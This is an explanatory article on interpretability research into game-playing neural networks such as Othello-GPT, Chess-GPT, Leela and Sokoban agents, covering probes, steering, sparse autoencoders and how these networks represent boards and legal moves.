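# Interpretability of game-playing networks: what they reveal that image and text models do not

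## Game-playing networks and the tools for reading them

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network's internal numbers carry and how the network turns that information into an output. Most of this research concerns models of text and images, but a smaller branch studies networks that play board games and puzzles, chiefly chess, Othello and Sokoban. These networks share many of their building blocks with larger models, but their tasks are fully known. A program can list every piece on a chessboard, every legal move and, with some caveats, the best move. If a researcher claims that part of a network tracks a knight, a few lines of code can check the claim against thousands of positions.

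The networks differ in their inputs, outputs and training, and these differences limit what a researcher can learn from each.

### Four kinds of network

The best-known design comes from AlphaZero, a program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its network receives a chess position as a stack of 119 8-by-8 grids of numbers. Twelve grids mark where each type of piece stands for each side, others do the same for the seven previous positions, and the rest hold details such as castling rights. From this input $s$, the network computes a policy and a value, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability to each of 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value head outputs $v$, a prediction of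 the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win).

AlphaZero does not simply play the move with the highest probability. A tree search, which is a separate program around the network, tries out moves and replies. Each simulation follows moves that have a high probability, a high predicted value and few earlier visits, until it reaches a position that the network has yet to evaluate. In training the program ran 800 simulations per move and then chose a move in proportion to how often the search had visited it. The finished games became the training data. With $z$ as the result of the game and $\pi$ as the distribution of visits, training reduced

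$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's outcome, the middle term penalises a policy that differs from the search result, and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ small. The policy therefore gradually learns to match the search. For chess, training took 44 million games of self-play, starting from random weights and using no human games.

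Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero whose networks anyone can download. Interpretability researchers usually switch off the search so that their findings describe the network alone, which plays much worse without it. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings for one Leela network on the Elo scale of playing strength: 2292 when it played its policy's top move, and 2858 with 400 simulations of search. A lead of $D$ Elo points means an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, so the version with search has an expected score of about 96 percent against the version without it.

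Othello-GPT receives the moves of a game but not the board. Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each move places a disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. When neither player can move, the player with more discs wins. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each game as a sequence of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty, and trained a small 8-layer language model to predict the next move. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the data held no strategy to learn. The data also did not include the discs' colours, which can change many times in a game.

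Karvonen (2024) applied the idea to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. His network, which others call Chess-GPT, receives the usual written record of a game one character at a time and predicts the next character. It was trained on 16 million games that people played on the website Lichess. Unlike random games, these contain evidence of the players' skill.

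Maia-3 predicts the move that a person of a given strength would play. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026, *Chessformer*) trained it on fast Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, resampled to give all skill levels equal weight. Its input is the current board, the previous seven boards and both players' ratings. A researcher can therefore hold the position fixed and change only the rating, which neither AlphaZero nor Othello-GPT allows.

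The last kind learns from reward alone, and most of the work on it uses Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes, one square at a time, onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents that output move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does, but have no tree search or built-in simulator of the puzzle. Training raises the probability of moves that led to more reward than the agent's value estimate predicted, and lowers it for moves that led to less.

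Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory with the same layout as the game grid. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers per square. The network runs through all three layers three times before every move, and its memory carries over to the next move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examine a network that also has three layers and runs through them three times per move.

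### Layers, attention and the residual stream

All these networks compute in layers. Each layer takes a set of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes the result on. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations, which interpretability researchers try to read. AlphaZero's original network and the DRC are convolutional, so each layer updates a square mainly from its close neighbours. Othello-GPT, Chess-GPT, Maia-3 and the newer Leela networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

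A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes an update to these vectors and adds it to them. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream, information from an early layer stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers can inspect the stream after any layer. In Chess-GPT, each vector has 512 numbers.

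Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. In the notation of Monroe and Chalmers (2024), who describe an earlier Leela transformer in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ receives the update

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W^V, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad e_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

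The score $e_{ij}$ measures how well a "query" from token $i$ matches a "key" from token $j$. The layer converts these scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one, and each token contributes to the update according to its weight. The layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices $W$, and each copy is called an attention head. The rest of the layer, a small network called the MLP, processes each token separately.

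How a network can be interpreted depends heavily on what its tokens are. In Othello-GPT a token is a move and in Chess-GPT it is a character, so nothing in the architecture ties an activation to a square. If such a network represents the board, it has to fit the whole board into the vectors for moves or characters. Maia-3 and the newer Leela networks use one token for each of the 64 squares, so an attention weight links two squares. Monroe and Chalmers found many heads in which a square attends mainly to squares a knight's or a bishop's move away.

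Ordinary position encodings for text suit chess poorly because they often treat nearby items as more important, while a bishop can cross between opposite corners of the board in one move. Chessformer therefore adds to $e_{ij}$ a correction computed from the whole board position. Its policy head also works with pairs of squares. It matches a query from the starting square with a key from the destination square, which gives a 64-by-64 table of moves, plus extra entries for pawn promotion. The square an activation belongs to is still only a hint about what it represents, since attention can carry information about any square into the vector of any other.

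### Tools for reading and changing activations

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. They keep the probe simple so that, if it predicts the property accurately on new examples, the network has most likely already done the hard part of the computation. A probe can still detect information that the network never uses, so researchers follow it with an intervention, in which they change activations during a run and measure the effect on the output.

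Activation patching copies activations from one input's run into another's. For example, two chess positions might differ by one pawn and have different best moves. If copying one square's activations at layer 8 from the first run into the second also switches the move, the information that decides between the moves passes through those activations. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average over many positions. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction, $x' = x + \alpha p$, where $p$ may come from a probe and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If $\alpha$ is too large, the computation breaks down. Karvonen's network, for example, produced illegal moves and random characters.

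Probes need a property that someone has defined beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b},$$

where the $\mathbf{d}_i$ are fixed directions and most of the coefficients $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ are zero for any one input. The standard training loss, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) give it in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, is $\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2 + \lambda\lVert \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\rVert_1$. One part rewards an accurate reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and the other rewards the use of few entries. Each entry is a feature, and the hope is that a feature responds to one recognisable thing. (A concept, by contrast, is a property that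 people can define, such as a pin, whether or not any feature matches it.) A transcoder is a close relative that takes the input of a network layer and reproduces the layer's output through a few features.

The logit lens needs no additional training. It feeds activations from an intermediate layer directly into the network's output layer, which shows the move the network would output if the computation stopped there. Early layers may give nonsense because the output layer was trained only on activations from the layer just before it.

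### What a game supplies

Researchers use all of these tools on language and image models too, but they usually lack a way to check the results there. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues turned to games because nobody has a list of the features a language model should contain, so nobody can count how many an SAE has missed. In a game they could write properties as functions from boards to 0 or 1, such as "there is a knight on f3" or "the bishop on f5 is pinned". Piece placement alone gives 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 such functions for chess, and a program computes all of them without error. Labels for photographs and ordinary text mostly rest on human judgement, although synthetic text and images can also have exact labels.

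The possible outputs are just as clear, because a program can list every legal move. A chess position has roughly 30 on average, so a researcher can compare the probabilities the network gives to all of them. Researchers can't list every sentence that might follow a paragraph.

Engines also provide estimates of how good each move is. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess engines, evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions, which produced 15.3 billion values. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds for each move. In their tournament it rated 2711 in this mode, against 2935 when it could spend about the same total time on the position as a whole. Stockfish can misjudge a position even after a long search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which it searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position as one it would normally be certain to win, although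 Leela had built a fortress (a defence that the stronger side cannot break) and held the draw. Exhaustive endgame tables give the perfect move, but only for positions with up to six, or in some cases seven, pieces.

A researcher can also edit a position and work out what should change. If one disc in Othello is flipped, the rules determine the new legal moves. In one chess position from Monroe and Chalmers, Black can trap a white rook by advancing a pawn to b4, because White's own pawn on b2 blocks the rook's retreat. Their network gave the advance a 37 percent probability. When the b2 pawn was removed, the trap no longer worked and the probability fell to under 5 percent, even though Black was now a pawn better off.

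Games such as chess have numerical ratings for both the skill of players and the difficulty of problems. The Lichess puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used are rated from 399 to 2867. However, ratings are comparable only within one pool of players. The largest network Ruoss and colleagues trained was rated 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs.

Finally, some of these networks learned without human examples. A language model that represents king safety may have learned the idea from chess books. AlphaZero learned only from the rules and its own games, so if its network represents king safety, the idea is useful for winning at chess and did not come from imitation. This reasoning does not apply to Chess-GPT and Maia-3, which learned from games between people.

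### One test from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Chess-GPT keeps track of its own knight on f3, the square in the sixth column and third row from White's side. She takes 10,000 positions with White to move, each from a different game outside the training data. A program replays the moves and writes 1 if a white knight stands on f3 and 0 if not. Say that 3,500 positions get a 1. For each position she records the 512 activations $\mathbf{a}$ after the sixth layer, and on 8,000 of them she trains the probe

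$$P(\text{knight on f3}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. She tests it on the other 2,000. A probe that always answered "no" would be right 65 percent of the time, so she also reports how many of the real knights the probe finds and how many of its reported knights are real.

A probe's accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Karvonen's probes classified about 75 percent of squares correctly even in networks with random weights, so only accuracy above that level counts as evidence of learning. Bush and colleagues instead used probes trained on the raw input as their baseline. That comparison shows why probing for the knight on f3 is a fair test of Chess-GPT but not of AlphaZero, whose input already contains a grid with a 1 on that square. When a network receives the board as input, researchers have to probe for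 something the input does not state directly, such as a pin or a future move.

Next she removes the knight from the network's representation of the board. After the opening 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6, she subtracts a multiple of $\mathbf{w}$ from the activations and leaves the text of the game unchanged. The probe will now classify f3 as empty, but this proves little, because she chose the change to have that effect. The network's move probabilities are a better test. Without the knight, five moves disappear (the knight's own, to d4, e5, g5, h4 and g1) and five become legal: the pawn on f2 can advance to f3 or f4, and the queen can go to f3, g4 or h5 along the diagonal that the knight was blocking. If probability shifts from the first group to the second, the network uses this representation to choose moves. If the probabilities of unrelated moves shift as well, the edit was too strong, or $\mathbf{w}$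 encodes more than the knight.

If a network receives the board as input, a researcher can delete a knight from the board and run the network again. A good probe for a knight on that square should then fall to near zero, while the probes for other squares should hardly change.

### What the choice of games costs

A feature in a language model often responds to recognisable words or topics, but a chess feature responds to positions, and a strong player has to work out what those positions have in common. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two layers of an earlier version of Maia-3, and printed annotated examples for the first 20 features of each layer. Many showed forks and pins. The researchers could make sense of others only after seeing which squares had activated them. They call these results preliminary.

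Exact labels also exist only for concepts that somebody thought to program. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues chose their strategic properties based on their own knowledge of chess and earlier work on AlphaZero, and acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to these preconceptions. A feature that matches none of the chosen properties may be noise or may represent a real concept that nobody has defined.

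The games are also narrow. Chess has far too many positions to memorise, and *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number at about 10<sup>47</sup>. But the rules of these games fit on a page, the same move in the same position always has the same effect, and nothing is hidden from the player. None of this is true of the world that text and photographs describe. If a method fails on Othello, where a program can check every answer, there is little reason to trust it on ordinary text, but success on Othello is much weaker evidence that it will work on text. The networks are small too. Chess-GPT has 25 or 50 million parameters depending on the version, and the largest Maia-3 has 79 million, whereas Monroe, Eilender and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion.

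## How a network trained on move lists represents the board

Othello-GPT is trained on move lists, which do not include the colours of the discs, although the colours determine which moves are legal. If it can still predict legal moves, it may have memorised statistical regularities in the lists, or it may compute the board from the moves and then work out which moves are legal.

Li and colleagues first measured how well the network follows the rules. They trained one version on random games and another on about 140,000 games between people. The first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time and the second's 5.17 percent, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they trained another copy on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. On sequences absent from its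 training data, this copy's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time. Recall of stored sequences can't explain this result, although different sequences can lead to the same board.

### The first probes and edits

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right 53 percent of the time. Linear probes reached at most 79.6 percent on the network trained on random games, and 71 to 73 percent on a network with random weights, which still preserves some information about past moves. Training the network made a much larger difference for a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer, which reached 98.3 percent on the trained network and about 74 percent on the random one. On the network trained on human games, the nonlinear probe reached at most 90.6 percent.

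Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form. The network therefore looked like a clear counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network stores a property as a direction in its activations. Linear probes and steering both rely on this idea, so the conclusion would have mattered well beyond Othello.

Because the hidden layer of a nonlinear probe may do some of the work itself, Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. They picked a square, chose a new state for it, and adjusted the activations $x$ in small steps until the probe reported the edited board:

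$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's output is from the edited board, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They changed only the vector for the latest move. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onward because later layers can otherwise restore the original disc from information the edit did not change.

The researchers compared the $N$ legal moves on each edited board with the network's $N$ most probable moves. Each illegal move on the network's list and each legal move missing from it counted as an error. Across 1,000 edits that produced reachable boards, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. For 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The unreachable boards are the stricter test because no training game could have contained them.

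The same technique can show which squares matter for a particular prediction. Li and colleagues changed the represented state of each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that make the move legal. In the network trained on human games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense if people choose moves for strategic reasons.

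### Why the colour labels failed

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the version trained on random games, but replaced the labels black, white and empty with "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc of the player whose turn it is. Their linear probes reached 75.0 percent accuracy with the colour labels. With the new labels, they reached 99 percent by layer 4 and 99.6 percent at best, slightly above the 98.7 percent of a nonlinear probe for colour.

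A short calculation shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let $o$ be +1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let $t$ be +1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. There are four cases:

| Turn $t$ | Owner $o$ | Colour $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (Black) | +1 (mine) | +1 (black) |
| +1 (Black) | −1 (yours) | −1 (white) |
| −1 (White) | +1 (mine) | −1 (white) |
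| −1 (White) | −1 (yours) | +1 (black) |

In every row $c = o \cdot t$, so colour is the product of owner and turn. Now suppose that some linear function $a\,o + b\,t + k$ were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two black cases require

$$a + b + k > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -a - b + k > 0,$$

which add up to $2k > 0$. The two white cases require

$$-a + b + k < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad a - b + k < 0,$$

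which add up to $2k < 0$. Both can't hold, so no such function exists. A probe with three labels has the same problem. It chooses between black and white by comparing two linear scores, and the difference between two linear scores is also linear.

This also explains the size of the failure. A linear probe can still learn whether a square is empty, because that does not depend on whose turn it is. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 percent of the time (the 53 percent of squares that are empty, plus half of the remaining 47 percent). The linear colour probes in the two studies reached 75.0 and 79.6 percent.

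A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication itself. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, the operation in the probe's hidden layer, two hidden units are enough for one square:

$$o \cdot t = \mathrm{ReLU}(o + t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-o - t) - 1.$$

The first nonlinear probe was probably reading two linear quantities, whether a piece belonged to the player to move or the opponent and whose turn it was, and combining them into the piece's colour. Its predictions about the board were correct, but it was a mistake to infer from the failure of linear colour probes that the network's representation was nonlinear.

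In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" suit the task better than "black" and "white". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules for Black become the rules for White if every disc changes colour, so a network that stores discs as "mine" or "yours" needs only one set of rules. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, switching between odd and even positions in the list as the turn changes.

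If ownership is a direction in the activations, adding that direction should be enough to change the network's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues repeated the intervention test with a single vector addition at each layer instead of the stepwise search. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", they pushed the activations in the "mine" direction. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as with the nonlinear method (0.12). Pushing towards "empty" to erase a disc left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method.

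Their random-network baseline is puzzling. They report 34 to 37 percent accuracy for a linear probe on a network with random weights, while Li and colleagues report 71 to 73 percent, and the paper does not explain the gap. Even always answering "empty" would do better than 37 percent. The main result holds either way, since 99.6 percent is far above both figures. A more substantive limit is that the probes become less accurate near the end of the game, when the network often has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. In those positions it may find legal moves without using the whole board.

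### What exact labels made it possible to notice

A probe can fail because the network doesn't represent the property, because the labels contain errors, or because the network represents a related variable that the researcher hasn't thought of. Someone who trains a probe for sincerity in text and gets 80 percent accuracy can't easily tell which of these is the cause, because people will disagree about which texts are sincere.

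In Othello, a program generated the colour labels, and they contained no errors. The network's predictions were almost always legal, and the nonlinear edits showed that it used information about individual discs. Something else therefore had to explain the low accuracy of the linear probes. Testing a new set of labels was also easy, since a program can relabel every disc in millions of positions without anyone having to judge them again.

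Even with exact labels, researchers still had to choose which variable to probe for. Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of black and white as researchers projecting their own preconceptions, since those are the colors a person sees on the board. They illustrate the general problem with Newton's law of gravitation, which uses the square of the distance between two objects. If a network stored that square, a researcher who probed for distance might call the representation nonlinear, while one who probed for squared distance would call it linear. Whether a network represents a property linearly therefore always depends on how the property is defined.

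### Other language models trained on Othello

Both studies used one small architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same two sets of games. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time, compared with between 34 and 77 percent after training on only 2,000 games. Pretraining on ordinary text usually didn't help and often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates on the full set of random games rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 percent.

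Yuan and Søgaard were concerned that probes can pick up spurious correlations, so they compared the models' activations with each other. They took the final-layer activations of two models for the same games, learned a linear map from one to the other, and measured the match by cosine similarity (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 that they are at right angles). Across seven pairs of models, the similarity ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes provided.

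That conclusion goes beyond what the comparison shows. Two models can have similar activations because both represent the board or because both record the same recent moves, and the similarity score compares the models with each other, not with the true board. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and their top predictions on the random games were still illegal in 27 to 38 percent of cases, so whatever they shared was not yet enough to follow the rules reliably. The study does show that more than one architecture can learn to predict legal Othello moves. The probes and edits remain better evidence that a network represents the board, because researchers can check them square by square.

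### Chess and the skill of the players

The version of Othello-GPT trained on human games had always given weaker results. Karvonen suspected that it had too few games to learn from, so he turned to chess, where he could use about 120 times as many. His 8-layer version of Chess-GPT made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time, and his 16-layer version did so 99.8 percent of the time. By the tenth turn, none of the 100 sampled games that the network played still matched a game in the training data.

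Karvonen's probes classified each square as one of 13 states: empty, or one of six types of piece on either side. They were right for 99.1 percent of squares in the smaller network and 99.6 percent in the larger one, compared with about 75 percent for the random-weight baseline. So a network can learn to represent the board accurately without training on random games. The result fits Karvonen's explanation about the amount of data but doesn't prove it, because he also used a different game.

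He adopted the "mine" and "yours" labels and trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves. The turn is constant within each set, so colour and ownership carry the same information. This avoids the problem with the product, but it also means the high accuracy can't show whether Chess-GPT represents colour or ownership. Settling this would require a single probe trained on both sides' moves, as in Othello.

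Strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position, so an estimate of skill should help a network predict the next move in a human game. Karvonen trained a linear probe to separate White players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger network and 69.3 percent of the time on a network with random weights. Predicting the exact rating was harder, with an average error of 150 Elo points compared with 215 for a random network, partly because most players in the data had similar ratings.

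To test whether the network uses its estimate of player skill, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. He then added the resulting vector to the network's activations while it played against Stockfish's weakest level. From the normal starting position, this raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, but subtracting the vector lowered it to 11.9 percent. The gain from adding the vector was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7 to 43.2 percent.

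The reason may be that random opening moves look like the moves of weak players. The skill probe classified 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill, and a network trained to predict human moves should then predict weak moves. Adding the vector appears to partly reverse this effect. But strong and weak players' games also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of position they reach, so the vector may encode some of those differences too.

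### How far researchers can edit the board

Karvonen also edited the network's representation of the board, using the same kind of subtraction as in the earlier example of the knight on f3. In each of 5,000 positions, he deleted from the representation the piece that the network was about to move. This raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41 percent to 92.0 percent for the larger network and 90.4 percent for the smaller one. When he chose the edit strength separately for each position, the share rose to about 98 percent, but that figure is an upper bound because he chose the strength by checking whether the moves were legal. The edits also had side effects. Deleting a pawn on c2, for example, made his probes' readings of the other pawns less clear.

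Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) found similar limits with far more edits in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. They trained a 12-layer chess network on 94 million Lichess games and made nearly 500,000 edits. They measured how much of the network's total probability goes to legal moves, which uses more information than a few sampled moves. After an edit that removed a piece, 88.8 percent of the probability was on moves legal on the new board, compared with 41.0 percent without an edit. Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely improved on making no edit.

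The direction of the edit matters much more than its size. When Davis and colleagues added a random vector of the same length, the network's top choice stayed the same in 98.75 percent of cases, compared with 0.05 percent when they used the probe's direction. Some edits still failed regularly, particularly attempts to remove a black queen from a1, a corner on White's side of the board. Black queens rarely stand there, and the researchers suspect a link to pawn promotion, which is rare in the data and handled poorly by the network.

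The best layer for an edit can differ from the layer where a probe reads the board most accurately. In the network of Davis and colleagues, probes were most accurate at layers 7 and 8, while edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Karvonen found a similar pattern in his 8-layer network, where single-layer edits succeeded 7.7 percent of the time at the first layer, 85.5 percent at the best layer and 42.5 percent at the last. Edits work less well at early layers because the network has not yet computed the board, and at late layers because it has already used the board to choose a move.

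Davis and colleagues also asked whether the network represents a position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. They collected different move sequences that end in the same position and compared the activations. At every layer, these were more similar than the activations for unrelated positions, and the difference grew with depth, reaching 0.70 in average cosine similarity at the last layer. This is consistent with the network representing the board and gradually discarding the order of the moves. But sequences that reach the same position usually share many moves, which may account for some of the similarity.

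One example from Davis and colleagues shows the precision of these edits. After 1.e4 d5, the network gave 75.8 percent probability to moving its e4 pawn, which can capture on d5. Davis and colleagues added and subtracted four probe directions so that the represented board had Black's pawns on d7 and e5, as if the game had begun 1.e4 e5. This blocks the e4 pawn, and the probability of moving it became negligible. The network now gave 76 percent to moving the d2 pawn, which is legal, but people who reach this position usually move the knight to f3. Because the scores measure only legality, the edit counts as a success whether or not the network plays as it would after a real 1.e4 e5.

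## How the board and the legal moves are computed

A linear probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, but it does not show how the network computed that board from a list of moves. A transformer can't replay the game as a person would, placing one disc at a time and flipping the trapped ones. At any layer, the vector for move 30 can draw on moves 1 to 29 only through what earlier layers computed for them. The complete board after move 29 is available only at a fairly late layer, which leaves few layers to use it. Because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has eight layers, it has to compute each board largely afresh, from all the moves in parallel.

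Layers 0 to 4 mostly compute the state of the board, and layers 5 and 6 mostly work out which moves are legal. Layer 7, the last layer, appears to clean up the output.

### One rule on the edge of the board

Empty squares are easy to identify because discs never leave the board. A square is occupied if it is one of the four starting squares or appears in the list of moves. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces this computation to the start of the network. The vector for each move already records which square was played, and some attention heads in layer 0 pass this information to later positions.

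Ownership is harder to compute because a disc can change sides many times. A case study, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, describes a small circuit that applies the same rule in all games. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are not empty, the circuit pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" (called "yours" in the previous section).

Suppose Black has just played A4, on the left edge. White moves next, so Black's discs now count as "theirs". D4 is a starting square and always holds a disc, so if B4 and C4 are occupied, the row is full from A4 to D4. There are eight possible colourings of the other three squares:

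| B4, C4, D4 before the move | After Black plays A4 | Squares the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|
| black, black, black | unchanged | all three |
| black, black, white | unchanged | B4, C4 |
| black, white, black | unchanged | B4, D4 |
| black, white, white | unchanged | B4 |
| white, black, black | all black | all three |
| white, black, white | black, black, white | B4, C4 |
| white, white, black | all black | all three |
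| white, white, white | depends on the squares beyond D4 | all three or none |

In seven of the eight cases, the rule is always right about B4, but it is less reliable about C4 and D4. The cases are not equally common in real games. The rule doesn't use colour, only the latest move and the occupied squares. Both are available after layer 0, so a neuron in layer 1 can apply the rule. Later layers have to correct its errors.

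The case study suggests that the network builds its whole board by adding up many circuits like this one, but one example can't establish that.

### Testing neurons one by one

The rules for legal moves are easier to list, because a move only has to trap discs along one straight line. Across all directions and distances, each playable square has 15 to 18 patterns that make a move there legal, for a total of 960. Each layer's MLP has 2,048 neurons, enough for the network to detect every pattern separately.

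Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for such detectors by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, using data from 6,000 games. A decision tree predicts a number, here the neuron's activation, by following a path of yes-or-no questions. Each path had at most four questions, about the contents of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. The researchers then turned the paths that led to high activation into rules. For example, a neuron might fire when C1 is empty, D2 is "theirs" and E3 is "mine", which makes C1 a legal move along a diagonal.

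In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 percent). A tree describes when a neuron fires but not what effect its firing has. Of the four neurons whose firing best matched "G2 was just flipped", two wrote "G2 is theirs" into the residual stream and the other two had different functions.

To test the rules, Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the same neurons instead, especially in layers 5 and 6.

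A finer test used two patterns for each square, such as a diagonal and a row, either of which makes a move there legal. The researchers set the neurons for one pattern to zero. If the trees are right, the move should lose much more probability when that pattern makes it legal than when only the other pattern does. The average loss was 5.7 percentage points in the first case and 3.1 in the second. The probability fell below 1 percent of its original value 5.8 percent of the time in the first case and 1.5 percent in the second. On the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 block, these shares were 7.7 and 0.76 percent.

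The five- to tenfold difference in the paper's abstract refers to threshold measures like this one on the 48 outer squares. The average loss on those squares was only twice as large as in the control. Most moves also kept a substantial part of their probability after the ablation, so the network must also recognise legal moves in ways that don't depend on these neurons, which the experiment does not identify.

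### Many rules or one

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) describes the flipping of discs with a more general scheme. Each rule specifies a square, a direction and a number $n$. It holds when $n$ discs marked "mine" lie in that direction before a disc marked "yours" on the specified square. The rules restate Othello's rule for flipping discs separately for every line on the board. Singh and colleagues cite Maar's work as evidence of "flip" circuits that act across the whole board and carry changes of ownership from move to move. Their trees for individual neurons would miss these circuits.

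These results make it less clear that Othello-GPT relies on a collection of unrelated shortcuts. A programmer could check for legal moves with a short loop over squares, directions and distances. If a computer ran every pass of the loop at once, an observer would see 960 separate local checks and might not notice the loop. A general algorithm would therefore look like a set of local rules in a network that has to work in parallel. But the A4 rule does not fit this description, because it ignores the colours on which the real rule depends. Othello-GPT seems to combine systematic checks with shortcuts, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

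Researchers can also study the computation through the network's errors. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. About 11.5 percent of the games contained an illegal move, which is an error rate of roughly 0.2 percent per move. Li and colleagues found a much lower rate, 0.01 percent, for the network's top prediction. The rates differ because sampling sometimes picks moves with very low probability.

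Cao and colleagues also inserted illegal moves into randomly generated legal games and trained linear probes on the resulting activations. One probe separated legal from illegal moves with 89 percent accuracy. Another sorted moves into four classes with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance: legal moves, moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap no discs, and moves that only the opponent could legally make. It did worst on occupied squares, although occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute. One possible reason is that naming a square a second time doesn't change the set of occupied squares, so little in the activations is unusual.

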